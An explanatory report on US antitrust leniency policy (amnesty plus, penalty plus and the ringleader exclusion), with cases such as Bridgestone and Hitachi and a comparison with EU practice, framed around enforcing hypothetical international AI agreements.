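# Amnesty Plus, Penalty Plus and Ringleader Exclusions: Antitrust Leniency Rules and AI Agreements

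## How leniency works and what the three rules say

A cartel is a secret agreement among competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. In the United States this is a felony under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice prosecutes the companies and the people who ran the scheme. Since 1978 the Division has offered leniency, which is immunity from prosecution for the first cartel member that confesses, cooperates and meets certain other conditions. Under amnesty plus, which the Department now calls leniency plus, a company facing a fine for one cartel gets that fine reduced if it confesses to a second. Under penalty plus, a company that did not disclose a second cartel when it was sentenced for the first faces a harsher sentence once prosecutors find out. Under the ringleader exclusion, a participant that coerced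 others, or that clearly led or originated the cartel, cannot receive leniency.

Antitrust officials wrote these rules for price fixers, but anyone policing an AI agreement would also face secret violations that only the violators can fully document. An AI agreement is an agreement among states, or among states and developers, that limits or conditions AI development or computing power. The offence would be a hidden breach of that agreement, for example a forbidden training run that several parties carry out together, whereas in a cartel the agreement itself is the offence. The enforcing body, meaning whoever could receive confessions and set or reduce penalties, would take the Division's role. The first question is whether amnesty plus and penalty plus would bring further breaches to light after a party has admitted one or lost a case over one. The second is whether an AI agreement should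 include a ringleader exclusion, and how it should apply to a state-directed lab, meaning an AI developer whose government ordered, controlled or compelled its breach.

### The race to confess

Members of a working cartel have little reason to report it, and the customers who overpay seldom know. Members also try to hide the evidence. In *Cornerstones Of An Effective Leniency Program*, Hammond (2004) drew on his work as the Division's director of criminal enforcement to report that investigators routinely found code names, prepaid calling cards, falsified documents and incriminating papers hidden in attics. The members therefore largely hold the proof of who agreed to what, and leniency offers one of them lighter punishment in exchange for it.

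Without a leniency offer, a cartel member that goes to the authorities gives up its profits and incriminates itself, so each member can more or less count on the others to stay silent. With the offer, the first to confess pays no criminal fine, and everyone else faces prosecution on the evidence it brings. A member that would otherwise have stayed silent now has to guess how likely another is to confess, and the more it worries about this, the stronger its own reason to confess first. Hammond's example was a cartel of five that calls an emergency meeting, and one member doesn't come. He may have missed his plane or he may be with the prosecutors, and the others cannot tell which.

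Only one company per cartel can receive leniency. Hammond (2000), in *Detecting And Deterring Cartel Activity Through An Effective Leniency Program*, called this a "winner-take-all" approach and noted that some companies had lost by a few hours. In the worldwide vitamin cartel, the French company Rhône-Poulenc applied first and paid no fine, while its principal partners, Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF, paid fines of $500 million and $225 million. Since 1994 individuals have been able to apply on their own behalf, so a company may also be racing its own employees. Hammond's 2004 speech describes a secretary who tells the general counsel that she has been faxing draft price sheets to a competitor for her boss. If management delays, either she or her boss can go to the Division first and leave the company exposed to prosecution. By his account, few individuals apply, but the individual policy is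 valuable because it prompts companies to apply.

Hammond argued that the race for leniency starts only where sanctions are severe, cartel members fear detection and a company can predict how prosecutors will treat it. He thought a programme could work without prison sentences if the fines were severely punitive, but never as well as one where executives risk jail. He cited cartels that operated in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the United States. Their members told investigators that the executives did not want to go to prison. Congress had raised the maximum sentence from three years to ten that June.

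The Division's own history suggests how much predictability matters. Under the 1978 programme, prosecutors kept wide discretion over whom to forgive. About one company a year applied, and the programme uncovered no international cartels. In August 1993 the Division made leniency automatic for a qualifying company that confessed before any investigation, opened a second route for companies that came in later, and extended the automatic protection to directors, officers and employees who cooperated. By early 1999 it was receiving about two applications a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Antitrust Division's Corporate Leniency Policy* (1999).

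Officials credited the new terms, and they are probably partly right. But fines rose steeply over the same years, from a record of under $3 million in 1993 to $500 million by 2000, and a company facing a larger fine has more reason to confess under almost any terms. The figures also measure reporting, so they don't show whether the terms deterred companies from starting cartels. Hammond conceded in 2000 that there was no way to count the cartels that never formed.

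### Type A and Type B leniency

*Criminal Enforcement*, the antitrust chapter of the U.S. Department of Justice's handbook for prosecutors, the Justice Manual, sets out the current conditions for leniency. Type A leniency is for a company that confesses before an investigation has begun. Type B is for a company that misses Type A, usually because the Antitrust Division has already learned something about the conduct.

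On either route, the company must report promptly after discovering the violation. It must confess candidly and completely, as a corporate act rather than through isolated admissions by individual executives. It must use its best efforts to compensate the victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme. It must also fall outside the ringleader exclusion. The routes differ as follows.

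| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| What the Division may already know | Nothing about the cartel, from any source | Something, but not yet evidence likely to convict the applicant |
| Cooperation | Timely, truthful, continuing and complete | The same, and it must advance the investigation |
| Further test | None | The applicant is the first to qualify, and leniency would not be unfair to others |
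| Current directors, officers and employees | No charges if they cooperate | Protection at the Division's discretion |

An applicant can be limited to Type B leniency even before an investigation opens. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division’s Leniency Program* (2017), since replaced, an anonymous complaint, a private lawsuit or a press report was enough to rule out Type A, even if the Division had not yet acted on it. The difference matters most to executives, who can rely on protection under Type A but may not receive it under Type B. To decide whether Type B leniency would be fair, the Division considers the nature of the offence, the applicant's role in it, the applicant's criminal history and when it applied.

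A company could lose the race for leniency while it investigates itself, so the Division grants a "marker" that holds the applicant's place in line. While one applicant has the marker, no other can get one for the same conspiracy. Getting a marker takes little evidence. Under the 2017 guidance, an employee's account of an overheard conversation about price fixing could be enough. An initial marker commonly ran for 30 days. If the company then produces enough evidence, it receives a conditional leniency letter, and a final letter normally follows after the Division has finished prosecuting the other conspirators.

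Leniency protects against criminal charges for the cartel, but victims can still claim compensation. It also does not bind other prosecutors, so a company that bribed foreign officials to keep its cartel going would still be liable for the bribes.

### Amnesty plus and penalty plus

Amnesty plus grew out of a pattern in the Division's caseload. In February 1999, more than 30 grand juries were investigating suspected international cartels, and about half of those investigations had started with evidence found in an investigation of another market. Gary Spratling, then a deputy assistant attorney general, announced the policy in a U.S. Department of Justice speech that month and explained it with a hypothetical case.

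A widget producer has received leniency for reporting a widgets cartel, and a grand jury is investigating the other four producers, including XYZ, Inc. XYZ's lawyers, reviewing its files, find that its executives also took part in a separate sprockets cartel. The government doesn't know about this cartel because the company that reported the widgets cartel does not compete in sprockets. XYZ is too late for leniency on widgets, but it can still be first on sprockets. If it reports the sprockets cartel and qualifies, it pays no fine for that cartel and its cooperating staff face no charges over it. The "plus" is a further discount on the widgets fine, larger than XYZ could have earned by cooperating in the widgets case alone. Spratling called the discount substantial but gave no percentage.

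XYZ could have received leniency for sprockets without the new policy. Amnesty plus adds a smaller fine in the widgets case in return for information about sprockets. Hammond said in 2004 that the aim was to get companies already under investigation to report the full extent of their crimes. To the same end, the Division's prosecutors looked at what other products a culpable executive had priced and who had trained him, and they asked witnesses under oath whether they knew of collusion in any other market. A company in XYZ's position could conclude that the sprockets cartel might be discovered anyway, and that its partners in sprockets, reading about the widgets case, were thinking the same.

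The phrase "if it qualifies" means that XYZ must meet the ordinary conditions of leniency for the second cartel. If another sprockets maker has already confessed, or if XYZ was the clear leader of the sprockets cartel, XYZ cannot get the offer that Spratling described.

Penalty plus applies when XYZ knows about the sprockets cartel but settles the widgets case without reporting it. If the Division later uncovers the cartel and wins a conviction, according to Hammond, prosecutors will, "where appropriate", urge the court to treat the silence as an aggravating factor. They will ask for probation for the company and for a fine or jail sentence at or above the top of the range in the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which judges consult in setting punishment. The same goes for a culpable executive who kept quiet. Hammond put the company's fine at 80 percent or more of the sales affected by the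 second cartel, compared with no fine if it had confessed.

Hammond called penalty plus the stick to the carrot of amnesty plus. Both affect a company's decision whether to disclose the second cartel while the first case is open, but amnesty plus is more certain. If XYZ qualifies, it receives leniency for sprockets under published conditions. The extra punishment depends on proof that the company knew about the second cartel, a prosecutor who thinks it appropriate and a judge who agrees. Since Hammond argued that companies respond to what they can predict, one would expect penalty plus to influence them less than the size of the penalty suggests.

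Penalty plus was in use by 2004, but the Division added it to its standing guidance later. The Division first published its answers to frequently asked questions in November 2008. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Updated FAQs Provide Answers to the Antitrust Division’s Leniency Program* (2017) announced a new entry on companies that plead guilty to one antitrust offence and fail to report others.

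### The ringleader exclusion

The exclusion is the sixth condition on both routes. The applicant must not have coerced another party to take part, and it must be one that "clearly was not the leader or originator of that activity". The word "clearly" applies only to the second requirement. Individuals who apply on their own behalf face the same test. Where a cartel had two leaders or none, eligibility depends heavily on how the Division reads "the leader". A narrower rule, the coercion test, would keep only the first requirement, so that only those who forced others to take part would lose the chance of leniency.

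The rule has become stricter for Type B applicants. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy* of August 10, 1993, coercion or leadership automatically disqualified a company only under Type A. For Type B, prosecutors weighed these factors, along with how early the company came forward, when deciding whether leniency would be unfair to others. The 2017 guidance kept that wording. The current manual makes the exclusion a separate condition for both types, alongside the fairness test.

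The old Type B wording also comes closest, among the official texts, to giving a reason for the exclusion, which is that it would be unfair for the company that drew the others in to go free while they are punished. But the exclusion can make cartels harder to detect, because the organiser may well hold the best evidence and has less reason to confess if it cannot get leniency. The exclusion also fits poorly with the Division's general approach, which Hammond described in 2004 as looking for ways to make companies eligible rather than ways to keep them out.

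### The texts since 2022

The Division rewrote the policy on April 4, 2022 and moved it into the Justice Manual. Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates*, described the changes as the first since 1993. The most consequential change, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*, was the duty to report promptly. Under the 1993 text, a company that discovered its part in a cartel had to end its participation promptly, but it could then wait to see whether anyone else reported the cartel. Now a company that waits can lose leniency.

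There is no public record of any change to the three rules since March 2024, although the Division has dated the manual text inconsistently. In April 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* (2025) dated the text March 2024, but the version online in January 2026 dated it April 4, 2022. Both versions list the January 3, 2023 answers to frequently asked questions as current. The manual now also has a passage on mergers, under which a buyer that discovers a cartel at the company it is acquiring must, among other things, disclose it before the deal closes to benefit from a presumption against prosecution.

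The leniency rules have changed less than the policies around them. Sidley's *U.S. DOJ Implements Uniform Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Framework* (2026) explains that on March 10, 2026 the Department adopted a single policy on corporate self-disclosure for all its components except the Antitrust Division, which keeps its own. The Division has also begun, with the Postal Service, to pay whistleblowers. It announced the first reward, of $1 million, six months after the programme started, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's Revised Antitrust Corporate Compliance Guidance*. A Department official quoted in *New Whistleblower Program Adds 'Bit More Stick,' DOJ Says* (Koenig, 2026) presented the rewards as a complement to leniency. The rewards also make it riskier for a company to delay, since a tip from one paid insider is enough to close Type A leniency to every company in the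 cartel.

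## Amnesty plus and penalty plus in actual cases

How much either rule matters to a company depends on how American courts calculate cartel fines. Judges begin with the Sentencing Guidelines, which they must consider but need not follow. The base fine is 20 percent of the volume of affected commerce, which is roughly the company's own sales of the product while the cartel was influencing prices. Judges then assign the company a culpability score, which rises if the company is large, if senior managers took part or if it has offended before, and falls if it cooperates and accepts responsibility. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier, and multiplying the base fine by each gives the range for the fine.

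A company with $500 million of affected sales would have a base fine of $100 million. A culpability score of 8 carries multipliers of 1.6 and 3.2, giving a fine range of $160 million to $320 million. The Department of Justice (2019) applied the same multipliers to NHK Spring, a Japanese maker of hard-disk parts, to get a range of about $15 million to $30 million. The company and the prosecutors jointly recommended $28.5 million.

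The statute also limits fines above $100 million to twice what the conspirators gained or twice what their victims lost. To impose even the $160 million minimum in this example, the court would need a gain or loss of at least $80 million, unless the company agreed not to contest the point.

### Confessing or hiding a second cartel

Suppose the $500 million was XYZ's widget sales in Spratling's hypothetical case. If XYZ cooperates, it can ask for a fine below the range. Prosecutors recommended that KYB, a Japanese maker of shock absorbers, pay $62 million, 40 percent below the $104 million minimum, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Sentencing Memorandum Emphasizes Importance of Instituting Antitrust Compliance Programs*. The same discount would cut XYZ's fine from $160 million to $96 million. Amnesty plus is an additional discount, and every further ten percentage points off the minimum would save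 XYZ $16 million.

The Division publishes no rate for the extra discount. Its guidance lists three factors: the strength of the company's evidence of the second cartel, the significance of that cartel (its sales, geographic reach and number of participants), and the likelihood that the Division would have found it without help. If the executives who fixed widget prices also fixed sprocket prices, investigators would probably have found the sprockets cartel anyway, so XYZ earns a smaller discount for reporting it. XYZ earns more if a separate business unit ran the sprockets cartel with different competitors. The discount is therefore largest where XYZ has the best chance of avoiding detection, which is sensible because that is where it most needs an incentive to report. Quinn Emanuel's *Antitrust & Competition Update* (2017) found that the Division calculated the credit in the same way in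 its 2008 and 2017 guidance.

A company's lawyers would struggle to estimate how much amnesty plus or penalty plus would change its fine. Burtis, Oakes and Savio (2018), in *Bringing Light to the DOJ's Cartel Fine Methodology*, compared the plea agreements of 46 companies in the Division's investigation of car-parts makers, some of which involved amnesty plus or penalty plus. They found that discounts for cooperation did not correlate closely with anything an outsider could observe. Prosecutors may have had good reasons for each discount, but a company deciding whether to confess has to guess what they were.

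The stakes are easier to work out for the second cartel. Suppose XYZ also had $500 million of affected sprocket sales and the same culpability score.

| What happens with the sprockets cartel | Calculation | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| XYZ reports first and qualifies for leniency | None | $0 |
| Another company got there first, and XYZ earns a discount like KYB's | $160 million less 40% | $96 million |
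| XYZ pleads guilty at the bottom of the range | $100 million × 1.6 | $160 million |
| XYZ hid the cartel, and the court goes to the top of the range | $100 million × 3.2 | $320 million |
| XYZ also loses two points of cooperation credit, raising its score to 10 | $100 million × 4.0 | $400 million |

The last row explains Hammond's figure of 80 percent of affected sales, which is a base fine of 20 percent times the highest multiplier, 4.

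At the mild end of penalty plus, prosecutors ask for a fine somewhat above the bottom of the range, usually with probation. They can go further by refusing the two-point reduction in the culpability score, which raises the whole range. *A Matter of Trust*, a 2020 speech by Powers, then a senior Division official, lists both measures as responses to poor cooperation in general. At the severe end, Hammond threatened a fine at or above the top of the range.

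### Bridgestone

The best-known penalty plus case, which the Division cites in its own guidance, is that of Bridgestone, the Japanese tyre and rubber company. In October 2011 Bridgestone pleaded guilty to rigging bids for marine hose and bribing officials in Latin America, according to the Department of Justice's *Bridgestone Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty to Participating in Conspiracies*. It paid $28 million. European Rubber Journal's *Bridgestone to plead guilty in US marine hose case* reports that the company said at the time that the Department had called its cooperation "extraordinary". Bridgestone had shut the department responsible, closed a Houston office and dismissed many outside agents.

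When Bridgestone pleaded guilty over marine hose, it had not told prosecutors about a second cartel, in rubber parts fitted to car suspensions and engine mounts to reduce vibration. From at least January 2001 until at least December 2008, it had agreed on bids, prices and shares of sales with competitors that supplied Toyota, Nissan and other carmakers. The meetings had ended almost three years before the marine hose plea, but according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2014), the cartel continued to affect Bridgestone's sales until at least May 2012, seven months after that plea.

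In February 2014 Bridgestone agreed to plead guilty again and pay $425 million, which Goldfein and Keyte (2014) ranked as the fourth-largest criminal antitrust fine up to that point. The Department of Justice said in *Bridgestone Corp. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Price Fixing on Automobile Parts* that the company's failure to disclose the cartel in 2011 "was a factor" in the amount, but did not say how large a factor.

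Bridgestone's affected sales were about $750 million, so its base fine would have been $150 million. The actual fine of $425 million was 2.8 times that. With a culpability score of 8, the range would have been $240 million to $480 million, with the fine in the upper half. With a score of 10, it would have been $300 million to $600 million, with the fine in the lower half. The fine was within the range in either case, and prosecutors and the company agreed that no aggravating circumstance justified going outside it. On these figures, Bridgestone was treated more leniently than Hammond had threatened. The other consequence was a recommended three years' probation, with a yearly report on the company's antitrust compliance.

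Bridgestone could have avoided its $425 million fine by reporting the anti-vibration cartel in October 2011 only if leniency was still available then. The Division had been investigating car-parts makers since early 2010, and another company may already have confessed to the cartel. In that case, Bridgestone could have hoped only for a discount.

The case also shows that the "plus" in amnesty plus can be worth little. Even if prosecutors had waived the whole marine hose fine in return for a confession about car parts, Bridgestone would have saved $28 million, less than 7 percent of what it later paid. Nearly all of its incentive to confess came from ordinary leniency for the second cartel. The extra discount matters only when the first fine is large compared with the second.

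### Hitachi and Hoffmann-La Roche

Hitachi Automotive Systems was in that position. In 2013 it pleaded guilty to fixing the prices of starters, alternators and other electrical car parts and paid a fine of $195 million, which had been reduced because it helped the investigation. It had also belonged to a shock-absorber cartel from the mid-1990s until the summer of 2011. Prosecutors charged it over that cartel in 2016, and it agreed to a fine of at least $55.48 million. Even a further 10 percent discount on the first fine would have saved it about $20 million, more than a third of the second fine.

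The Department's explanation differed from the one it gave for Bridgestone. In *Hitachi Automotive Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty*, the Department of Justice said that Hitachi had "failed to uncover" the shock-absorber cartel while assisting the earlier investigation, but did not accuse it of hiding the cartel. For that failure, the Department recommended a substantial increase from the bottom of the range and three years' probation, which it presented as its usual approach to companies that miss part of their own wrongdoing.

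That rule is broader than the one Hammond described in 2004, because a company can now receive a higher fine for not looking hard enough. The rationale is that if penalty plus applied only to companies that knew about a second cartel, a company's lawyers would have a reason not to ask about other products. But a large company may search in good faith, miss a second cartel in a distant subsidiary and receive a higher fine.

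Comparing KYB with Hitachi shows the difference that penalty plus made. KYB had fixed the prices of shock absorbers over almost the same years as Hitachi. Its fine was larger in dollars, but prosecutors set it 40 percent below the minimum, while they set Hitachi's above the minimum. Some of that gap may reflect the quality of each company's cooperation or KYB's compliance efforts rather than penalty plus.

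Hoffmann-La Roche, the Swiss drug and vitamin maker, is a common example of why prosecutors wanted such rules. In 1997 it pleaded guilty to fixing the price of citric acid and paid $14 million. Its vitamin cartel was still running, and one of its executives lied to investigators who asked about vitamins that year. In 1999 Roche pleaded guilty over vitamins as well and paid the $500 million fine described earlier.

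Neither rule existed in 1997, so the case can't show how well they work, but it does raise a doubt about amnesty plus. Roche could already have sought leniency for vitamins that year, unless the ringleader exclusion barred it, and it chose to continue the cartel. A discount on a $14 million fine would hardly have changed that decision. The prospect of a much heavier sentence for staying silent might have changed it, but only if Roche had thought the cartel was likely to be discovered.

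### Amnesty plus in the car-parts investigation

Cases in which amnesty plus worked are harder to document. The main candidate is the car-parts investigation, which became public in February 2010 with raids on several manufacturers in Detroit. By 2013, 20 companies had agreed to pay more than $1.6 billion. The Division eventually charged 48 companies and 65 executives over more than fifty parts, and Burtis and colleagues report fines totaling more than $2.9 billion.

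Mondaq's *The Implications of DOJ's Auto Parts Price Fixing Enforcement Actions* attributes the plea agreements reached by 2013 to amnesty plus. The explanation is plausible because the industry closely resembles Spratling's hypothetical. A parts maker typically sells several products and faces different rivals in each, so every confession can put pressure on partners who know of other cartels.

But investigators had other ways to find cartels in additional car parts. Raids turn up documents about more than one product, and companies that plead guilty promise to help with more than their own case. Bridgestone's agreement required it to cooperate in investigating other rubber car parts as well as anti-vibration products. Amnesty plus can be credited with a particular case only if a company volunteered the information in exchange for the discount and would not have done so otherwise. The public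 totals don't separate those cases from the rest.

The older official figures have the same problem. Spratling reported that about half of the international investigations had started with evidence from another market, but he did so in the speech that announced amnesty plus, so the policy cannot have produced those cases. His figure is more useful as a baseline for how often one investigation led to another before the discount was on offer. More recently, 36 of Spain's 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 rested on leniency applications. Another eight came from evidence of other offences that inspectors found during searches prompted by a leniency application, according to Lapenta (2023), *The future of leniency programmes*, a background paper for the OECD.

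The published cases are also a skewed sample, because every penalty plus case is one in which the threat did not work. If the threat works, the company confesses and becomes a leniency applicant, and the Division keeps applicants' identities confidential. Powers, for instance, declined to discuss press reports about the applicant in a cartel of tuna canners while describing the punishment of the other two companies. If a company successfully hides its second cartel, there is no case. The number of penalty plus cases could rise because companies are ignoring the rule or because investigators are getting better at finding what companies hide.

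Cases also cannot show whether the rules affect how many cartels form. Penalty plus presumably makes a second cartel less attractive, but amnesty plus could have the opposite effect, since in some economic models the prospect of a discount can encourage collusion. Answering the question from cases alone would require observing the same companies with and without the rules, including undiscovered cartels.

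### Adoption abroad and the fall in applications

Other countries have adopted amnesty plus without that evidence. Canada calls its version immunity plus, and the United Kingdom and South Korea also offer a discount on the first fine for reporting a second cartel. Brazil's 2011 competition law sets the reduction at one third, and India's 2024 leniency regulations allow up to 30 percent. Published figures help a company plan, and the American policy doesn't provide them, although a fixed rate also prevents officials from offering a larger discount for a confession they badly need. The European Commission, which fines cartels across the European Union, has no equivalent rule.

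Amnesty plus has spread while fewer companies have been asking for leniency of any kind. Between 2015 and 2021, applications fell by 58 percent in OECD countries and by 65 percent across the 51 jurisdictions for which Lapenta had complete data. The pandemic explains only part of the decline, because applications in 2019 were already 42 percent below their 2015 level. Some authorities, including those of Brazil, Italy and the European Union, later reported a recovery, but as of 2023 it was too early to tell whether the recovery would last.

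The count is rough because it includes companies that applied second or third as well as those that came first, and it treats detailed and thin confessions as equal. A few active programmes also dominate it. Six OECD countries each received more than 100 applications over the period, while 70 percent received fewer than 50. American officials were more reassuring about their own programme. Powers said in 2020 that requests for markers had stayed steady since the Division began offering some companies with good compliance programmes an alternative to a guilty plea. But he was speaking only months after that change and gave no numbers.

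Lapenta thought the fall in leniency applications probably had several causes, including victims' claims for damages, the cost of applying in many countries at once, and authorities that had come to rely on confessions and did less detection of their own. He doubted that leniency had deterred so many cartels that fewer were left to report. Studies in the United States and Europe suggest that the share of cartels escaping detection is high and has been fairly stable for decades, though these studies rest on strong assumptions.

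Two of those causes bear directly on the plus rules. A company that confesses to a second cartel exposes itself to a second set of damages claims, so the benefit of amnesty plus is smaller than the saving on the fine. The other cause, the reliance on confessions, matters more. Neither rule applies until an authority has caught a company in a first cartel, and in many places that depends on somebody applying for leniency. In the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, all but two of the investigations began with an applicant for immunity. If fewer companies make that first confession, and authorities do not replace it with their own detective work or with tips from paid whistleblowers, fewer companies will be eligible for amnesty plus or at risk of penalty plus.

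## Who has been treated as a ringleader

The ringleader exclusion could further reduce the number of first confessions, but how much depends on who counts as a ringleader. The Antitrust Division reads the rule so narrowly that, by its own account, it rarely excludes anyone. The European Commission began with a broader exclusion and narrowed it to coercers in 2002. Its case records also suggest that few cartels have a single identifiable leader.

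### The American test

The rule excludes "the leader or originator" of a cartel, which the Division interprets as a sole leader or originator. *Cartel Ringleaders and the Corporate Leniency Program* (Bos and Wandschneider, 2011) quotes the Division's 1998 guidance, under which any participant could qualify for leniency if the conspirators were co-equals or if two or more companies had led or originated the cartel. So if a cartel had two leaders, either can receive leniency by confessing first.

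Under the Division's January 2023 answers to frequently asked questions, a company counts as the leader only if it was "uniquely situated" among the participants and drove the cartel through its economic power or its influence over the others. Being the largest member or making the first invitation isn't enough. The word "originator" therefore has little effect, since a company that proposed the cartel and then took part on the same terms as everyone else can still receive leniency.

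The Division illustrates the test with a two-firm cartel and a dominant bid-rigger. In a two-firm cartel, neither company can fix the price without the other, so it is hard to call either uniquely situated. Both can normally apply, even though one must have approached the other first.

Whether a dominant bid-rigger is treated as a ringleader depends on how it used its position. Suppose one contractor wins most of a city's paving work and hires its smaller rivals as subcontractors. If it simply takes its turn in a rotation of winning bids, its size does not disqualify it from leniency. If it decides who wins each tender, and the others go along because they depend on it for work, it is leading the scheme and will probably be denied leniency. It may also have coerced the others, which would disqualify it even if another company had helped to lead, because the coercion rule applies to every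 company that coerced someone.

The Division reads the rule narrowly because it wants as many companies as possible to have an incentive to come forward. A broad reading would worry many potential applicants, because most active cartel members have at some point hosted a meeting, proposed a price or recruited someone.

Outsiders can't check how rare exclusion is, because the Division keeps applicants' identities confidential. Its statement also covers only companies that applied. A company whose lawyers concluded that it was the clear leader may never have asked for a marker, so it wouldn't be counted as excluded.

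The narrow reading has mattered more since the 2022 rewrite made the exclusion automatic for Type B applicants too. Clifford Chance (2022) listed the leader-or-originator role among the points the rewrite affected, and saw a general move from bright-line rules to more discretionary standards.

Further changes are possible. *US DOJ official eyes changes to antitrust leniency program* (Wilts, 2025) reported that Omeed Assefi, a senior Division official, expected "material changes" to the programme before he left. In June 2026, a former Division official still treated the published answers as current in King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division’s New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026).

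### How Europe narrowed its exclusion

The European Commission's first leniency notice, in 1996, followed the American policy closely. A company could not receive immunity, or a very substantial reduction in its fine, if it had instigated the cartel, compelled another company to take part or played "a determining role". Such a company could still get a reduction of 10 to 50 percent.

European law defines these roles more broadly than the Division does. Bos and Wandschneider take the definitions from a 2006 judgment in BASF's case against the Commission. An instigator persuades or encourages other companies to set up or join a cartel. A leader is a significant driving force in running it, for example by being the first to raise prices. Neither role requires the power to impose anything on the other companies. Suggesting a cartel to a competitor can therefore make a company an instigator in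 Europe, while in the United States the invitation alone does not make it the originator. Several companies can also be significant driving forces in the same cartel, whereas the Division's test of being uniquely situated can fit only one.

The Commission considered the American approach to joint leaders in its decision on an amino acids cartel led by Archer Daniels Midland and Ajinomoto. It acknowledged the argument that co-equal leaders cannot play a determining role over each other, and that leniency would give them a reason to confess first. It rejected the argument because it thought leniency for leaders would upset the balance between rewarding cooperation and deterring future offenders with fines. In five cases under the 1996 notice, ringleaders asked for immunity or a reduction of more than half, and the Commission refused because of their role.

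The 2002 notice opened full immunity to instigators and leaders, and the 2006 revision kept it open. Under what is essentially a coercion test, a company cannot receive immunity if it took steps to coerce others to join the cartel or remain in it, but it can still earn a reduction. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Revised EU Leniency Notice*, the first company to qualify for a reduction gets 30 to 50 percent off its fine and the second gets 20 to 30 percent, if each provides evidence of significant added value.

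| Rule | Who cannot receive immunity | What they can still get |
|---|---|---|
| US leniency policy | Coercers, and a single clear leader or originator | A discount for cooperating after a guilty plea |
| EU notice of 1996 | Coercers, instigators and companies with a determining role | A reduction of 10 to 50 percent |
| EU notice of 2006 | Coercers | A reduction of up to 50 percent |

An excluded company can earn a partial discount under both the American and European rules, which narrows the gap between them. KYB, for example, received 40 percent off the minimum fine in the United States without leniency. The rules differ more in how they treat executives. The European Commission fines companies, whereas managers of a company excluded under the American rules also lose the protection from prosecution that comes with corporate leniency.

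The Commission still holds ringleaders more responsible than other cartel members, but it does so by raising their fines. In the cases that Bos and Wandschneider studied, it raised ringleaders' basic fines by 30 to 85 percent, about 42 percent on average. In the vitamins case, it raised Hoffmann-La Roche's basic fine by 50 percent for leadership, then cut the increased amount by 50 percent for cooperation. Leaving other adjustments aside, a basic fine of €100 million would rise to €150 million and then fall to €75 million. An ordinary member with the same basic fine and discount would pay €50 million.

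Under the present notice, a leader that confesses first and receives immunity pays no fine, so the surcharge falls only on leaders that confess too late or not at all. This seems a better answer to the complaint about unfairness than the American exclusion, because the Commission can punish a leader more heavily without denying immunity to a company that may hold the best evidence. It is still open to the objection that an organiser can recruit its competitors, profit for years and then escape any fine by reporting them.

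### Proving coercion

Once leadership no longer disqualifies a company, the meaning of coercion matters much more. Every cartel needs to discipline members that cheat, usually by threatening to cut prices until they comply. If that counted as coercing a company to "remain", almost any active member could lose immunity. A workable test has to require more than ordinary retaliation, such as a dominant supplier threatening to cut off a smaller company that wants to leave. Even then the line is difficult to draw, because a large company that threatens to undercut a small one is threatening to compete on price, which competition law normally encourages.

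Evidence of threats can also be unreliable. The people best placed to describe them usually work for the other cartel members, and they have a motive to exaggerate because a company that was bullied into a cartel looks less guilty than one that joined willingly. Emails or recordings from the time would therefore be much stronger evidence than accounts given after the investigation began.

The worst outcome for an applicant is to lose immunity after confessing. An American applicant at first receives only a conditional letter. If another cartel member later produced convincing evidence of threats by the applicant, the applicant could be prosecuted despite having handed over its own evidence. Future applicants would then have reason to worry, particularly large companies whose ordinary dealings with smaller rivals might look like pressure in hindsight. An authority can reduce this risk by defining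 coercion narrowly and asking about it before the company hands over most of its evidence.

### How often a cartel has one leader

Bos and Wandschneider examined 75 decisions in which the European Commission fined cartels between January 2000 and January 2011. They counted a cartel as having a ringleader only if the Commission had explicitly named one and raised its fine for that reason. That happened in 14 cases, a little under one in five. Four of those cartels had one ringleader, nine had two and one had three.

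The number of leaders in a cartel had little to do with how many members it had. The carbonless paper cartel had eleven members and one leader, Arjo Wiggins Appleton, while a Belgian beer cartel had four members and two leaders, Interbrew and Alken-Maes. Market share was more closely tied to leadership, since the largest company was a ringleader in at least 11 of the 14 cases. The American rule does not treat size as proof of leadership, but any company it excludes is likely to be large.

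The leaders did quite different jobs, and most did several.

| What the ringleaders did | Cases (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Put the agreement into effect first, or announced price changes first | 10 |
| Organised communication, for example by hosting or chairing meetings | 9 |
| Approached other companies and persuaded them to join | 6 |
| Acted as a representative or intermediary | 6 |
| Used a dominant position to discipline unwilling companies | 3 |

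Much of this work was administrative. Hoechst hosted, organised and paid for the European meetings of a cartel in sorbates, which are food preservatives. In the marine hose cartel, Bridgestone allocated tenders among the members and sent out bidding instructions. Siemens gave encrypted mobile phones to fellow members of an electrical switchgear cartel. These companies would have had excellent evidence to offer, but handling a cartel's administration doesn't necessarily make a company its driving force. In vitamins, BASF and Hoffmann-La Roche took turns announcing price increases, which looks more like a partnership than a cartel with one leader.

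The Commission had sufficient evidence of coercion in only three cases, far fewer than the word "ringleader" might suggest. Bos and Wandschneider were surprised by how small a part coercion played.

Judging roughly from these figures, the American rule would seldom exclude a company. If the Division had handled all 75 cartels and agreed with the Commission about who led them, leadership would have disqualified nobody in ten of the 14 ringleader cases, because those cartels had at least two leaders. In the other four, about 5 percent of the total, a single leader might have lost leniency. Even if the three coercion cases were all different from those four, only seven cartels, or 9 percent, would have had an excluded member.

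The true share could be higher. The Commission had to defend any increase in a fine on appeal, so it probably named leaders only where its evidence was strong, and Bos and Wandschneider treat their count as a lower bound. Better evidence could also move some cases the other way, since a cartel with one proven leader may have had a second whose role the Commission couldn't prove. Known cartels may also differ from those that authorities never find. Most of the ringleader cases involved manufacturers of fairly uniform products, so the pattern may differ in other industries.

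The switchgear cartel shows how hard it can be to count leaders. Siemens led it alone for most of its life, but Alstom took over when Siemens left for a time, and Areva kept the role after acquiring Alstom's business. The cartel had three leaders in total but usually only one at a time. Under the 1998 wording, all three could argue that they qualified for American leniency. Prosecutors could reply that Siemens had been uniquely situated for most of the period, and the published test doesn't settle the question.

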